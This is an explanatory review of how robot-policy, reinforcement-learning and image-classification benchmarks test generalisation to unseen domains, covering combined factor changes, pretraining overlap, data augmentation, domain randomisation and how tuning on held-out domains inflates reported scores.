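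Because the unfamiliar tasks can differ in several ways at once, the 26-point drop can't be traced to a single factor. The time limit may contribute to the low scores on familiar tasks. Xiao and colleagues allowed only 1.1 times as many steps as people needed on average, so a slow but competent policy could fail.

The single-factor tests used the two best policies, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, and 18 of the scenarios. They covered 268 settings of 33 properties, changed one at a time. Each setting was first checked to confirm that the simulated task could still run and that its goal was the same. The score is how much of its undisturbed performance a policy keeps, where 100 means no loss. The table gives the two policies' average score for some of these properties.

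| Property | Performance kept, depending on the setting |
|---|---|
| Robot's starting state | 13.6 to 89.0 |
| Random errors in the robot's movements | 30.4 to 90.9 |
| Sideways or vertical shift of the image | 64.2 to 102.5 |
| Diffuse lighting | 91.7 to 102.7 |

The mildest change to the starting state did less harm than a large image shift, but the most severe did far more. The two policies could also react differently to the same change. As Xiao and colleagues rotated the image from 18° to 30°, π0.5 steadily lost performance while DeepThinkVLA held steady, leaving them 40.6 points apart at 30°.

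The size of the change mattered in Factor World as well. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of camera and table positions from 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres in each direction, the gap roughly doubled, even though the policies had trained on the wider range.

### Changing several factors at once

In Factor World, Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of the seven factors and compared each pair with the harder of its two factors. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the success rates after each change separately and $P_{A+B}$ is the rate after both, their measure is

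$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}$$

For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and 6%, so the second change made little difference. The same was true on the real robot, where success was 52.8% with a new table texture alone, 55.6% with a new texture and background, and 50.0% with a new texture and distractors. The paper concludes that researchers can study the factors one at a time.

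Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after testing OpenVLA-OFT on 15 pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts for each. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the success rate for every pair was 18% to 51% lower than for the harder change alone. The agent succeeded in 57.3% of attempts with a new camera view, 39.1% with a new starting pose, and 19.1% with both.

This need not mean that the changes interact. If two changes do independent damage, each should remove its usual share of the successes. Starting from OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% on unchanged tasks, that predicts

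$$97.1\% \times \frac{57.3}{97.1} \times \frac{39.1}{97.1} \approx 23.1\%$$

for the camera and starting pose together, not far above the measured 19.1%. The same calculation gives a figure 3 to 13 points too high for each of the 15 pairs. Most of the extra loss is therefore what one would expect from two separate problems, and a smaller part suggests that they make each other worse. The largest shortfall was for a new camera view with a new background, where the prediction is 50.6% and the result was 37.7%.

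Xie and colleagues' results don't rule out that each change lowers success independently either. If it did, the real robot would succeed 51% of the time with a new texture and background, and 46% with a new texture and distractors. A few dozen attempts are too few to distinguish these rates from the measured ones. In simulation, a change that lowers success by only a few per cent by itself would also lower it by only a few per cent more when combined with another change, which is within their 6% band. Many of the factors probably had little effect, because all of them had varied in the simulated training. OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, had trained on LIBERO's nearly constant scenes.

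Xiao and colleagues combined more changes and tested all 12 policies:

- Movement errors and a new starting state left the policies with 16.5% of their undisturbed performance on average.
- Movement errors, a resized target object, a shifted image and a vertical camera change left 8.5%.
- A combination of eight changes, including the background, lighting direction and image noise, left 2.9%.

Xiao and colleagues describe this as a loss that grows as the disturbances spread from one category to three (control, spatial structure and vision). But the number of changes also rose from two to four to eight, and the combinations aren't nested, since only the first includes a new starting state. They had also searched for combinations that hurt both π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA badly. The results show that some combinations defeat nearly every policy, but not how a policy would do under a typical mixture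 of disturbances.

The policies ranked differently from one combination to another. X-VLA kept 52.4% of its performance in the first test, more than any other policy, but 3.5% in the second.

Training on a combination of changes can make an agent more robust to them. Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 on the set of four changes, and its robustness score on the same changes in other scenarios rose by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which changes one factor at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points. But that data contains no movement errors or resized target objects, so the difference may come from the choice of factors as much as from combining them.

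### Why do the rankings disagree?

The table compares the main results by the percentage of original success that an agent keeps after one change. Averages over several policies or pairs hide the variation described above.

| Change | Real robot (Xie and colleagues) | Platform game (Cherepanov and colleagues) | Ten robot policies (Fei and colleagues) | Two robot policies (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
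| Background | 97 | 47 | 75 | – |
| Lighting | 91 | 20 | 67 | 92–103 |
| Distractors | 88 | 69 | – | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 50 | – | 31 | – |
| Starting pose | – | – | 34 | 14–89 |

Differences in training explain much of the disagreement about backgrounds. The real robot had trained with many backgrounds and succeeded nearly as often when the background was new. Several of the platform-game agents had trained only on black backgrounds, and they did far worse than agents trained on three colours or on photographs. The average of 47% therefore depends heavily on how many of the agents trained only on black. Xie and colleagues give a similar explanation for why new backgrounds were the easiest change for their real robot but harder than new lighting or distractors in simulation.

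Changes to different factors can't be compared by size. A 30° turn of the camera and a new shade of wallpaper have no common unit, so a researcher can move a factor up or down the ranking by choosing larger or smaller changes. Cherepanov and colleagues also chose their 34 pairs after a trial run with the same learning algorithm, to include both mild and severe failures. They warn that the ranking might differ for another kind of agent.

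Differences between the simulators and between the agents explain some of the remaining disagreement between the benchmarks. The platform-game agents learned from scratch, acted on a single image, and had to time their jumps precisely to reach the finish. Many of the robot policies had a second camera close to the gripper, which protected them from some changes in lighting. Both results could therefore be correct, even though lighting was the second-worst problem in one benchmark and a minor one in another.

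Changes in camera viewpoint cause failures most consistently across these studies, although the platform game study didn't test them. The evidence about starting poses is limited because both studies that tested them used policies trained on LIBERO, where the robot's starting pose hardly varies. Changing the starting pose might cause far fewer failures in a policy trained from many starting poses.

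## Can a domain be called unseen after broad pretraining or data augmentation?

Agents often learn from more than a benchmark's own training set, such as LIBERO's. Many start from a network that someone else pretrained on a large collection of images, and many also train on altered copies of their own images. A domain is still unseen only if neither source included anything from it. Researchers can check the alterations because they chose them, but they can check the pretraining images only if they know what the collection contained.

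### Test classes in the pretraining data

The clearest check of this kind comes from zero-shot image recognition, in which a program has to name kinds of object for which it had no labelled training pictures. It gets a description of each class instead, usually a list of attributes, such as stripes and hooves for a zebra. The program learns from other classes how image features relate to attributes, then assigns a new image to the class whose attributes fit best.

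Zero-shot image classifiers usually take their features from a pretrained network. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) examined one such network, which had been trained on labelled pictures of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large image collection. Those classes included 7 of the 12 "unseen" test classes in the aPY dataset, among them zebra, wolf and mug, and 6 of the 10 test classes in AWA1, a dataset of animals. Xian and colleagues argue that extracting features is part of training, so a test on these classes isn't zero-shot.

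They made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them among the 1,000. They then ran 13 methods on the old and new splits. The table gives the average accuracy across the 13 methods.

| Dataset | Old test classes in the pretraining data | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.3% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
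| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |

On AWA1, every method scored 8.7 to 27.6 points lower on the new split. SAE dropped from first place to ninth, so the old split had also been misleading about which methods worked.

On aPY, where a similar share of the classes overlapped, nine of the 13 methods did better on the new split. The new splits changed which classes were tested as well as whether the network had seen them, so easier classes could have hidden a loss on aPY, and harder ones could have exaggerated the loss on AWA1. Xian and colleagues also noticed that all the methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest of the old test classes. Exposure may have helped, but ImageNet's classes may simply be easier to recognise. The network had clearly seen some of the old test classes, but how much the methods gained from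 that is uncertain.

*A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues, 2021) found even more overlap in video. Most video networks train first on the Kinetics-400 dataset, which covers 70 of the 101 kinds of action in the test dataset UCF101 and 29 of the 51 in another, HMDB51. Comparing names alone would have missed some of these. For example, the UCF101 class "typing" mostly shows people at computers, which Kinetics labels "using computer". The researchers also ran a Kinetics-trained network on the test videos to see which label it chose. Their split, TruZe, moves every overlapping class into the training set and tests only on the others.

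Six methods were 1.1 to 8.9 points less accurate on TruZe than on random splits of the same size. E2E had the smallest drops, 1.1 and 1.7 points, and its developers had removed overlapping classes from Kinetics before pretraining. This pattern would be expected if exposure during pretraining had caused the larger drops.

But Gowda and colleagues describe three of the other methods as using hand-crafted features, which need no pretraining, and these methods lost 5.6 to 8.4 points. If the published results used those features, TruZe must also be harder for some other reason. The actions left after removing everything similar to Kinetics may be unusual.

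### How much of the score comes from pretraining?

Another way to gauge the influence of pretraining is to limit what a network can learn afterwards. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures, trained it further on several styles of image, and tested it on a style they had left out. They did the further training either by fine-tuning, which can change the whole network, or by linear probing, which changes only the last layer and so makes the network depend much more on what it learned from ImageNet.

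The network scored 97.7% with linear probing and 97.4% with fine-tuning when the held-out style was photographs, compared with 45.9% and 77.1% when it was sketches. ImageNet consists of photographs, so the network could recognise the held-out photographs without learning much from the other styles, but it needed those styles to recognise sketches. A method for generalising across styles could therefore score well on photographs just by preserving what the network learned in pretraining.

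Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or pretraining on images without labels. After label-free pretraining, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning, which they interpret as a sign of reduced leakage. At least part of this change has a simpler explanation. A network trained without labels is less likely to arrange its features by category, so a single new layer will have trouble telling categories apart from those features, regardless of which images the network has seen.

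Unlabelled images still count as exposure, as they did for LUSR's seen target domains. The benefit can be large. Xian and colleagues tested the GFZSL method with and without unlabelled images of the test classes. The images raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 94.9% on AWA1's old split, but made a difference of only half a point on SUN.

### Altered training images

Data augmentation alters the training images, for instance by changing their colours, so that the agent learns to ignore such changes. These alterations can expose the agent to the variation that the test is supposed to hold out, even if no image from the test domain enters training.

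*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. An agent learns to control a simulated body, such as the two-legged Walker, in an environment whose appearance never changes. Some tests then change the colours of the background, floor and body, while others play a video in the background. Each test therefore seems to hold out a whole factor of variation, either colour or background.

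Hansen and Wang altered the training images in two ways. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes the colours and blurs some of the texture but keeps the shapes. Random overlay blends the image $o$ with a photograph $\varepsilon$ from Places, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of scenes:

$$o' = (1 - \alpha)\,o + \alpha\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

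An agent trained with random convolution has already seen the Walker in many colours before the colour test, and one trained with random overlay has already seen it mixed with many real scenes before the video test. The particular test colours and videos may still be new to the agent, but each test now holds out only some values of a factor that already varied during training.

The table gives average returns over five tasks. SODA, Hansen and Wang's method, uses the altered images to train the encoder but trains the policy on unaltered ones.

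| Training | Video backgrounds | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 521 | 568 |
| SODA with random convolution | 583 | – |
| SODA with random overlay | 810 | 826 |

Hansen and Wang report, from learning curves, that random convolution worked well on the colour test but helped much less than overlay when the background was a video. They suspect that random convolution varies fewer things, such as textures and local changes of colour. Overlay worked well on both tests, even though a blended photograph looks very little like a recoloured scene. So augmentation can't work only because the altered images closely resemble the test images.

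Training on the test colours did not guarantee success either. Hansen and Wang trained one agent on the same distribution of random colours that the test used. On a task of pushing a cube with a robot arm, this agent averaged 7.8 in the colour test, compared with 7.2 for an agent trained without the colours and 18.0 for SODA with overlay. The agent trained on random colours also did worse than the agent trained without them in the original environment (9.3 against 14.5), so the changing colours probably made the task harder to learn.

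A score can also depend heavily on which alteration the researchers picked. Hearn and colleagues trained their agent, USRA, with random convolution, and it kept its score on Walker under new colours. The score fell from 949 to 862 when a video replaced the background, and to 245 when the video covered the entire backdrop and the floor disappeared. The colour result alone would have greatly overstated how well the agent copes with unfamiliar scenes.

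Some researchers choose a different alteration for each test. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) report average returns of 930 in the colour test and 853 in the harder video test. The colour result comes from agents trained with random convolution, and the video result from different agents trained with random overlay. Someone deploying an agent would have to choose the alteration before knowing whether the colours or the background will change.

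*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes a fairer setup. Each batch of training images gets one of two alterations at random, so the same agent can be tested on both. Even then, the agent has trained on both kinds of change, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform with a moved camera or a different floor plan.

### Randomised physics

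Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings during training, often by drawing new values for each episode. When the settings are physical properties such as mass or friction, a researcher can compare the training range with the test range exactly.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five levels of randomisation. The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms and tested them in two fixed sets of 15 environments. In the "shifted" set, every property is well above or below its normal value. Body mass, for example, is 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times normal.

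| Randomisation in training | Mass in training (normal = 1) | Is the shifted mass within the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | No |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | Partly |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | Yes |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | Yes |

The test environments are the same in every row. They are unseen for an agent trained with narrow randomisation, but well within the training range of one trained with extensive randomisation. Whether a test environment is unseen therefore depends on how each agent was trained, so a benchmark's designers can't guarantee that it will be unseen for every agent.

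"Partly" also needs qualifying, because each test environment changes five properties at once (mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length). If the researchers drew the values independently and evenly, only about one shifted environment in 80 would have all five within the moderate training range, so almost every test would include at least one value the agent had never experienced.

Covering the test range in training didn't reliably improve the results. Agents trained with broad or extensive randomisation did not consistently beat those trained with narrow or moderate randomisation in the shifted environments. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well even though the test values were outside its range. Hamed and colleagues explain that wider ranges make the task harder to learn and give the agent less practice in any one part of the range.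 Their transfer results come from the best training run for each configuration, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run would do.

### Two meanings of zero-shot

In the audits of image and video recognition, "zero-shot" means that no stage of training used the test classes. Researchers who build agents from large pretrained models often use the term to mean that nobody gave the model demonstrations of the task or changed its weights for the test.

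StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) spells out this second meaning. Auriga is a harness, the software that connects a model to its surroundings, in this case a simulated robot. It measures the scene, shows the model a preview of each motion, and stops the robot when a motion goes wrong. The model is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. A test counts as zero-shot under three conditions:

- Before the test, nobody tries out the target task in order to develop prompts, programs or skills specific to it.
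- The agent receives no demonstrations.
- The agent attempts each case once, without a reset.

The model's weights also stay fixed. Within an attempt, the agent may write programs, inspect the scene and recover from a dropped object.

None of the conditions concerns the model's pretraining. GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on descriptions of similar tasks, pictures of similar scenes or code for similar robots, and outsiders have no way to find out. The test is zero-shot in the sense that the agent had no practice or examples for it. That is useful to know if you want a robot to do a new job without setting it up first, but it doesn't establish that the domain was unseen.

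Auriga's developers also had some exposure to the test tasks. They improved the harness over 13 versions, using the robot's failures to decide which tools to add. They tracked their progress on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. Between version 4 and the final version, the success rate over all 42 tasks rose from 36.2% to 57.7%, and the second figure is the reported result. StellarEdge AI kept task-specific code and prompts out of the harness, which makes crude overfitting less likely. But failures on these tasks could still influence the choice of general tools, so the tasks don't meet the stricter definition of unseen. (The next section takes up the effect of such choices.)

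The results on a second benchmark, RoboCasa365, are better evidence that the harness generalises. The frozen final version succeeded in 73.2% of attempts. On tasks with several steps, its success rate was 67.5% for those labelled "seen" and 57.5% for those labelled "unseen". Such labels normally indicate whether a task is in the benchmark's training data for robot policies. If they do here, they don't show what Auriga had been exposed to, because it uses no such policy, and the "unseen" tasks probably had a lower success rate because they are harder.

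The label can also make an unequal comparison sound fair. In *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to plan a robot's actions in a simulated museum and supermarket. They report that it beat several much larger models on "in-domain" benchmarks, where the larger models were "evaluated zero-shot". Only the small model had been specially trained on the kind of task in the test. The result is good evidence that specialised training can make up for a model's smaller size, but it doesn't show which model would do better in a place none of them had trained for, such as a hospital.

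### Audits, new domains and private tests

An overlap audit is the most direct remedy, but it needs access to the pretraining data and can leave too little to test. Gowda and colleagues found that 13 of the 16 classes in a third video dataset, Olympics, overlapped with Kinetics, so they dropped Olympics. The broader the pretraining, the fewer ordinary objects and actions will remain after an audit, and results on the few strange ones left may poorly predict performance in everyday use.

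The alternative is to keep the test classes and remove everything similar from the pretraining data, as E2E's developers did with Kinetics. This isolates the effect of exposure better because researchers can test the same classes before and after the removal. A fair comparison would also need a model pretrained with an equal amount of unrelated data removed, since having less data may itself lower the score. Gowda and colleagues call the approach promising but say it requires a lot of computation. A model trained on a large part of the web would require far more, and only the company that holds the data could do it.

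Making new test material avoids the need to search old data, but new pictures are not necessarily a new domain. Xian and colleagues collected 37,322 new photographs of the 50 animals in AWA1, none of them from the original dataset. On these photographs, the 13 methods averaged 69.3% accuracy with the old split and 53.0% with the new one, almost the same as on the original photographs. Although the network had never received these photographs of leopards, it had already learned what leopards look like. A new kitchen is a weak test of a household robot for the same reason if its cupboards, lighting and layout resemble those of thousands of kitchens in the pretraining data.

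New material also loses its value as a test once it is public, because later models may train on it. Organisers can delay this by keeping test environments private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Developers can practise on public environments, but the foundation scores models on unpublished ones. A model therefore cannot have trained on published solutions to the test puzzles, whatever else its pretraining data included.

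Keeping some environments private gives only partial protection. To test a company's hosted model, the organisers have to send it observations from the private environments, which is one reason to regard such a set as only semi-private. The public environments also familiarise developers with the format. Private environments that closely resembled the public ones would be new in much the same limited way as held-out seeds in Procgen.

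Keeping a test private also doesn't establish how much of a score is due to the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, which control which parts of a long interaction remain available to the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models, since the standard harness doesn't depend on who made the model. The 99.9% is a result for GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI's software.

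Different pretraining can't explain this 37-point gap, because the model was the same. Auriga's results depended on software in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo attempts with the benchmark's reference harness and in 57.7% with Auriga, although a higher reasoning setting may also have raised the second figure.

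## How does tuning on held-out domains spoil the test?

If researchers keep whichever version of an agent scores highest in a held-out domain, that domain is no longer unseen, because they have fitted the agent to it even though the agent never trained there. Researchers usually have several versions to choose from. They try different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or DARLA's β), random seeds and methods, and they save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different points in training.

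Part of the resulting rise in the score is luck. Suppose 20 versions of an agent are equally good, but their measured scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 scores will be about 9 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on fresh episodes would remove this error. The rest of the rise comes from some versions being better suited to that domain. This advantage would remain in the retest, but it may disappear in the next new domain.

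Luck is a particular problem with agents because training them takes so much computation that many scores rest on a few runs. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that the scale of typical experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. They write that researchers commonly test agents on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience.

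Readers can allow for selection when researchers disclose it, as Hamed and colleagues did with their best training runs and StellarEdge AI did with its 13 versions of Auriga. This is harder in the CARLA experiment, where Xing and colleagues evaluated the best of three trained models without stating how they had identified it. They may have used the evening score, in which case noon and rain played no part in the choice, but if they used the noon score, the choice was fitted to noon.

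### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem in image classification. In domain generalisation, a program trains on labelled pictures from several domains and then has to classify pictures from another. Some papers in the field did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three selection rules:

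- **Training-domain validation:** set aside some data from every training domain, and choose the version that is most accurate on all of it combined. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave one domain out:** train on all but one of the training domains, measure accuracy in the one left out, and repeat until each has had its turn. Choose the hyperparameters with the best average and retrain with them on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
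- **Oracle selection:** choose the version that is most accurate on data from the test domain.

For an agent, the first rule means comparing returns on new episodes in the source domain. The second rule needs at least two source domains, so it wouldn't work for CarRacing, where the policy trained in only one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They don't accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods, but they included it for comparison. They limited each method to 20 queries of the test domain, one for each choice of hyperparameters, and only with the final checkpoint. Without some limit, a researcher could train on the test domain.

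### What happened to the claimed gains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods on seven image datasets under all three rules. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The baseline was plain training, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error. One of the methods compared with it was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

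Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, consists of red and green handwritten digits in two classes. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, a digit's shape indicates the correct class 75% of the time in every domain. Colour does so 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, but in the third the relationship is reversed. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the test domains.

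| Selection rule | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Plain training, all seven datasets | Best other method, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle selection | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

IRM beat plain training by nearly 12 points on Colored MNIST with oracle selection, but was slightly behind with training-domain validation. IRM had a small lead in the oracle average over all seven datasets (69.2 against 68.9), but this came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six, it averaged 1.8 points less than plain training.

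No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Some earlier methods had probably looked good because researchers compared them with a weak baseline, so oracle selection doesn't necessarily explain every earlier gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's plain training beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, among other things.

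Later studies mostly agree. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) found that none of the methods it tested consistently beat plain training on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on time series such as brain recordings and phone sensor data. On five real datasets, plain training averaged 66.4% and the best alternative averaged 67.6%.

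Oracle selection raised plain training's score by 1.9 points in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, and a similar rule raised it by the same amount in WOODS. Both gains are larger than the best rival method's lead over plain training under training-domain validation. A paper that used oracle selection for its own method but not for the baseline could therefore report a respectable improvement without having a better method.

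Some gains remain under controlled selection, however. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods using training-domain validation. SWAD, which looks for solutions that still work when the network's weights change slightly, came first with each pretrained network they used. It scored 69.0% against 65.7% for plain training with one network, and 73.8% against 71.8% with another.

### One setting for every domain

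The published CarRacing scores show how much selection alone can change a result. Xing and colleagues ran DARLA with three values of β, which controls how strongly the encoder separates the factors in an image. C1 and C2 are the two unseen domains.

| β | Source (A1) | C1 | C2 | Mean of C1 and C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 846 | −66 | 631 | 283 |
| 30 | 851 | −73 | 807 | 367 |
| 100 | 779 | 182 | 540 | 361 |
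| Best β for each unseen domain | – | 182 | 807 | 495 |

A researcher who chose β by the source score would pick 30 and report a mean of 367. One who chose the best β for each unseen domain would use 100 in C1 and 30 in C2, and report 495. The second figure is 35% higher, although both researchers would have the same trained agents. LUSR averaged 740 in these two domains, so its lead over DARLA would shrink from 373 points to 245.

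This is probably not just luck, because β = 100 also did far better than the other values in B3, which, like C1, adds new patterns to the image. But anyone who has to choose β before knowing whether the colours or the patterns will change can't expect to get 495.

The source score is not very reliable for choosing β here either. It is less than 6 points higher for β = 30 than for β = 10. A slightly different set of training runs could have reversed that order and led to the choice of β = 10, which would have lowered the mean in the unseen domains to 283.

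Now suppose the researcher could see the scores in C1 and C2 but had to use one β for both. The best choice would again be 30, with a mean of 367, so looking at the test scores would bring no advantage. In general, if $A_d(h)$ is the score of setting $h$ in domain $d$, and there are $K$ test domains, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d} \max_h A_d(h) \;\ge\; \max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d} A_d(h)$$

The left side (495 in the example) allows a different setting in each domain, while the right side (367) requires one setting for all of them.

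Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model in several domains for this reason. They split the six domains in each of two image datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, into two groups of three, then trained on one group and tested on the other. They defined leakage as the accuracy under oracle selection minus the accuracy under training-domain validation, and measured it when one, two or three test domains had to share hyperparameters.

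| Test domains | Leakage with one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Using three test domains instead of one reduced leakage by 35% to 79%. The leakage was never much more than a percentage point, which is small compared with IRM's 18-point gain from oracle selection on Colored MNIST. Still, differences of about a point often determine how methods rank on these benchmarks.

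Under the proposal, every domain kept for testing is one fewer for training. Most of the datasets that Yu and colleagues used have only four domains, and on those they continued to test one domain at a time. The proposal also doesn't fully prevent test results from influencing tuning. Yu and colleagues point out that even under a strict selection rule, researchers could use test results beforehand to decide which range of hyperparameters to search.

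### When a whole field tunes to the same test

A fixed test can also influence which methods researchers invent. Suppose every laboratory chooses its hyperparameters without using the test domains, but publishes a method only if it beats the previous best in the same few test domains. Other researchers then build on the published methods. After many rounds, the surviving methods suit those domains.

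*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) calls it "method overfitting" when a learning method, and not just the policy it learns, is fitted too closely to a particular problem. Its extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Researchers already know the best policy, so a "learning algorithm" that used it from the first episode and never changed it would beat every real competitor, even though it couldn't learn anything.

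They propose replacing the single environment with a generated family:

$$G = \langle \Theta, P \rangle$$

where $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $P$ gives the probability of drawing each one. A helicopter task might have a different wind in every trial, for instance. Researchers can study the family as much as they like, but they don't know which member the agent will face.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues tested this in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They made families of environments from Mountain Car and two other standard tasks by varying the noise, the starting conditions and the scale of the observations. They compared three kinds of learner. One adapted to the range of values it observed, another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third received the correct range in advance. For each kind, they tried 3,024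 configurations on 25 tuning environments and ran only the best one on 100 new environments.

The adaptive learner did significantly better than the fixed one in all three families and about as well as the one given the range. In a single familiar environment, a designer could have set the range in advance, so adapting would have brought no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the families to favour the adaptive learner. The experiment shows that this kind of test can reveal an ability to adapt, but not that the learner would do well elsewhere.

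Researchers can still overfit to the generator if it is public, as it is in Procgen, where anyone can study the program that makes the test levels. Whiteson and colleagues suggested keeping the generator secret, giving researchers only a fixed sample of environments for tuning, and having a trusted third party run the tests. They thought this was practical for competitions but probably not for comparing agents over the years, because the generator would have to stay secret the whole time.

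Specialisation is not always a fault, though. Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting when a method suits the environments it is meant for, even if it fails elsewhere. They call it overfitting when the method suits the test at the expense of those environments. Whether a driving agent tuned to rain is overfitted therefore depends on where people intend to use it.

### When the training domains choose the wrong model

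Selecting a model without using the test domain keeps the test valid, but it can lead researchers to choose a bad model. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents can differ drastically in test performance even when they all earn optimal rewards in training.

A misleading cue can make matters worse. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built a dataset of artificial signals in two classes. The high-frequency part of a signal matches the correct class 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency part matches it 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% in the test domain. On the training domains, a model that uses the low frequencies scores about 85% and one that uses the high frequencies scores 75%, so training-domain validation will select the wrong model, however much data it has.

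When models were selected by training-domain validation, all nine methods scored about 10% in the test domain on this dataset and two similar ones. Guessing would give 50%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 51% to 59% and a related method, VREx, scored 50% to 64%. The candidates had included better models that training-domain validation did not select.

But most of these better models did little better than guessing. IRM and VREx clearly exceeded 50% only on the artificial signals, where they still fell well short of 75%. Oracle selection had mostly found models that no longer followed the misleading cue but had not learned the right one.

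Li and colleagues try to correct the validation data without using the test domain. Suppose most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. For each cow on grass in the validation set, they look for a camel on grass, so that a model can't score well just by recognising grass. Their full method, which also balances the training data this way, reached 71.2% on Colored MNIST, close to the maximum of 75%.

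However, their method can identify the misleading feature only if that feature's relationship with the correct answer differs between training domains. It could not do so in CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every training level.

### A separate validation domain

A common compromise is to reserve one domain for choosing the model and another for the final test. Zhang and colleagues tried this with American hospital records, predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They added a misleading feature, a copy of the correct answer with errors. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the test region.

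The score is how often a model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. With plain training, selecting the model on data from the training regions gave a score of 0.305, while selecting it on the validation domain gave 0.678. Without the misleading feature, plain training scored about 0.87.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately placed the validation domain between the training and test regions, so it showed in advance how the test would differ. When the copy was less accurate in training (wrong for 20% to 40% of patients), the same change in selection raised plain training's score only from 0.694 to 0.697. On the unmodified hospital data and X-rays, using the validation domain brought no clear improvement. A validation domain helps most when it exposes the same misleading cue as the test, and researchers often can't know that cue in advance.

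In CarRacing, the seen target domains B1 to B4 could have been used to choose β. DARLA's average score across them is highest with β = 30, while its worst score among them is highest with β = 100. The researcher would have to decide beforehand whether to use the average or the worst score, though here the choice makes little difference, since the two values of β give mean scores of 367 and 361 across C1 and C2. Once used to choose β, the B scores would no longer be an independent measure of transfer.

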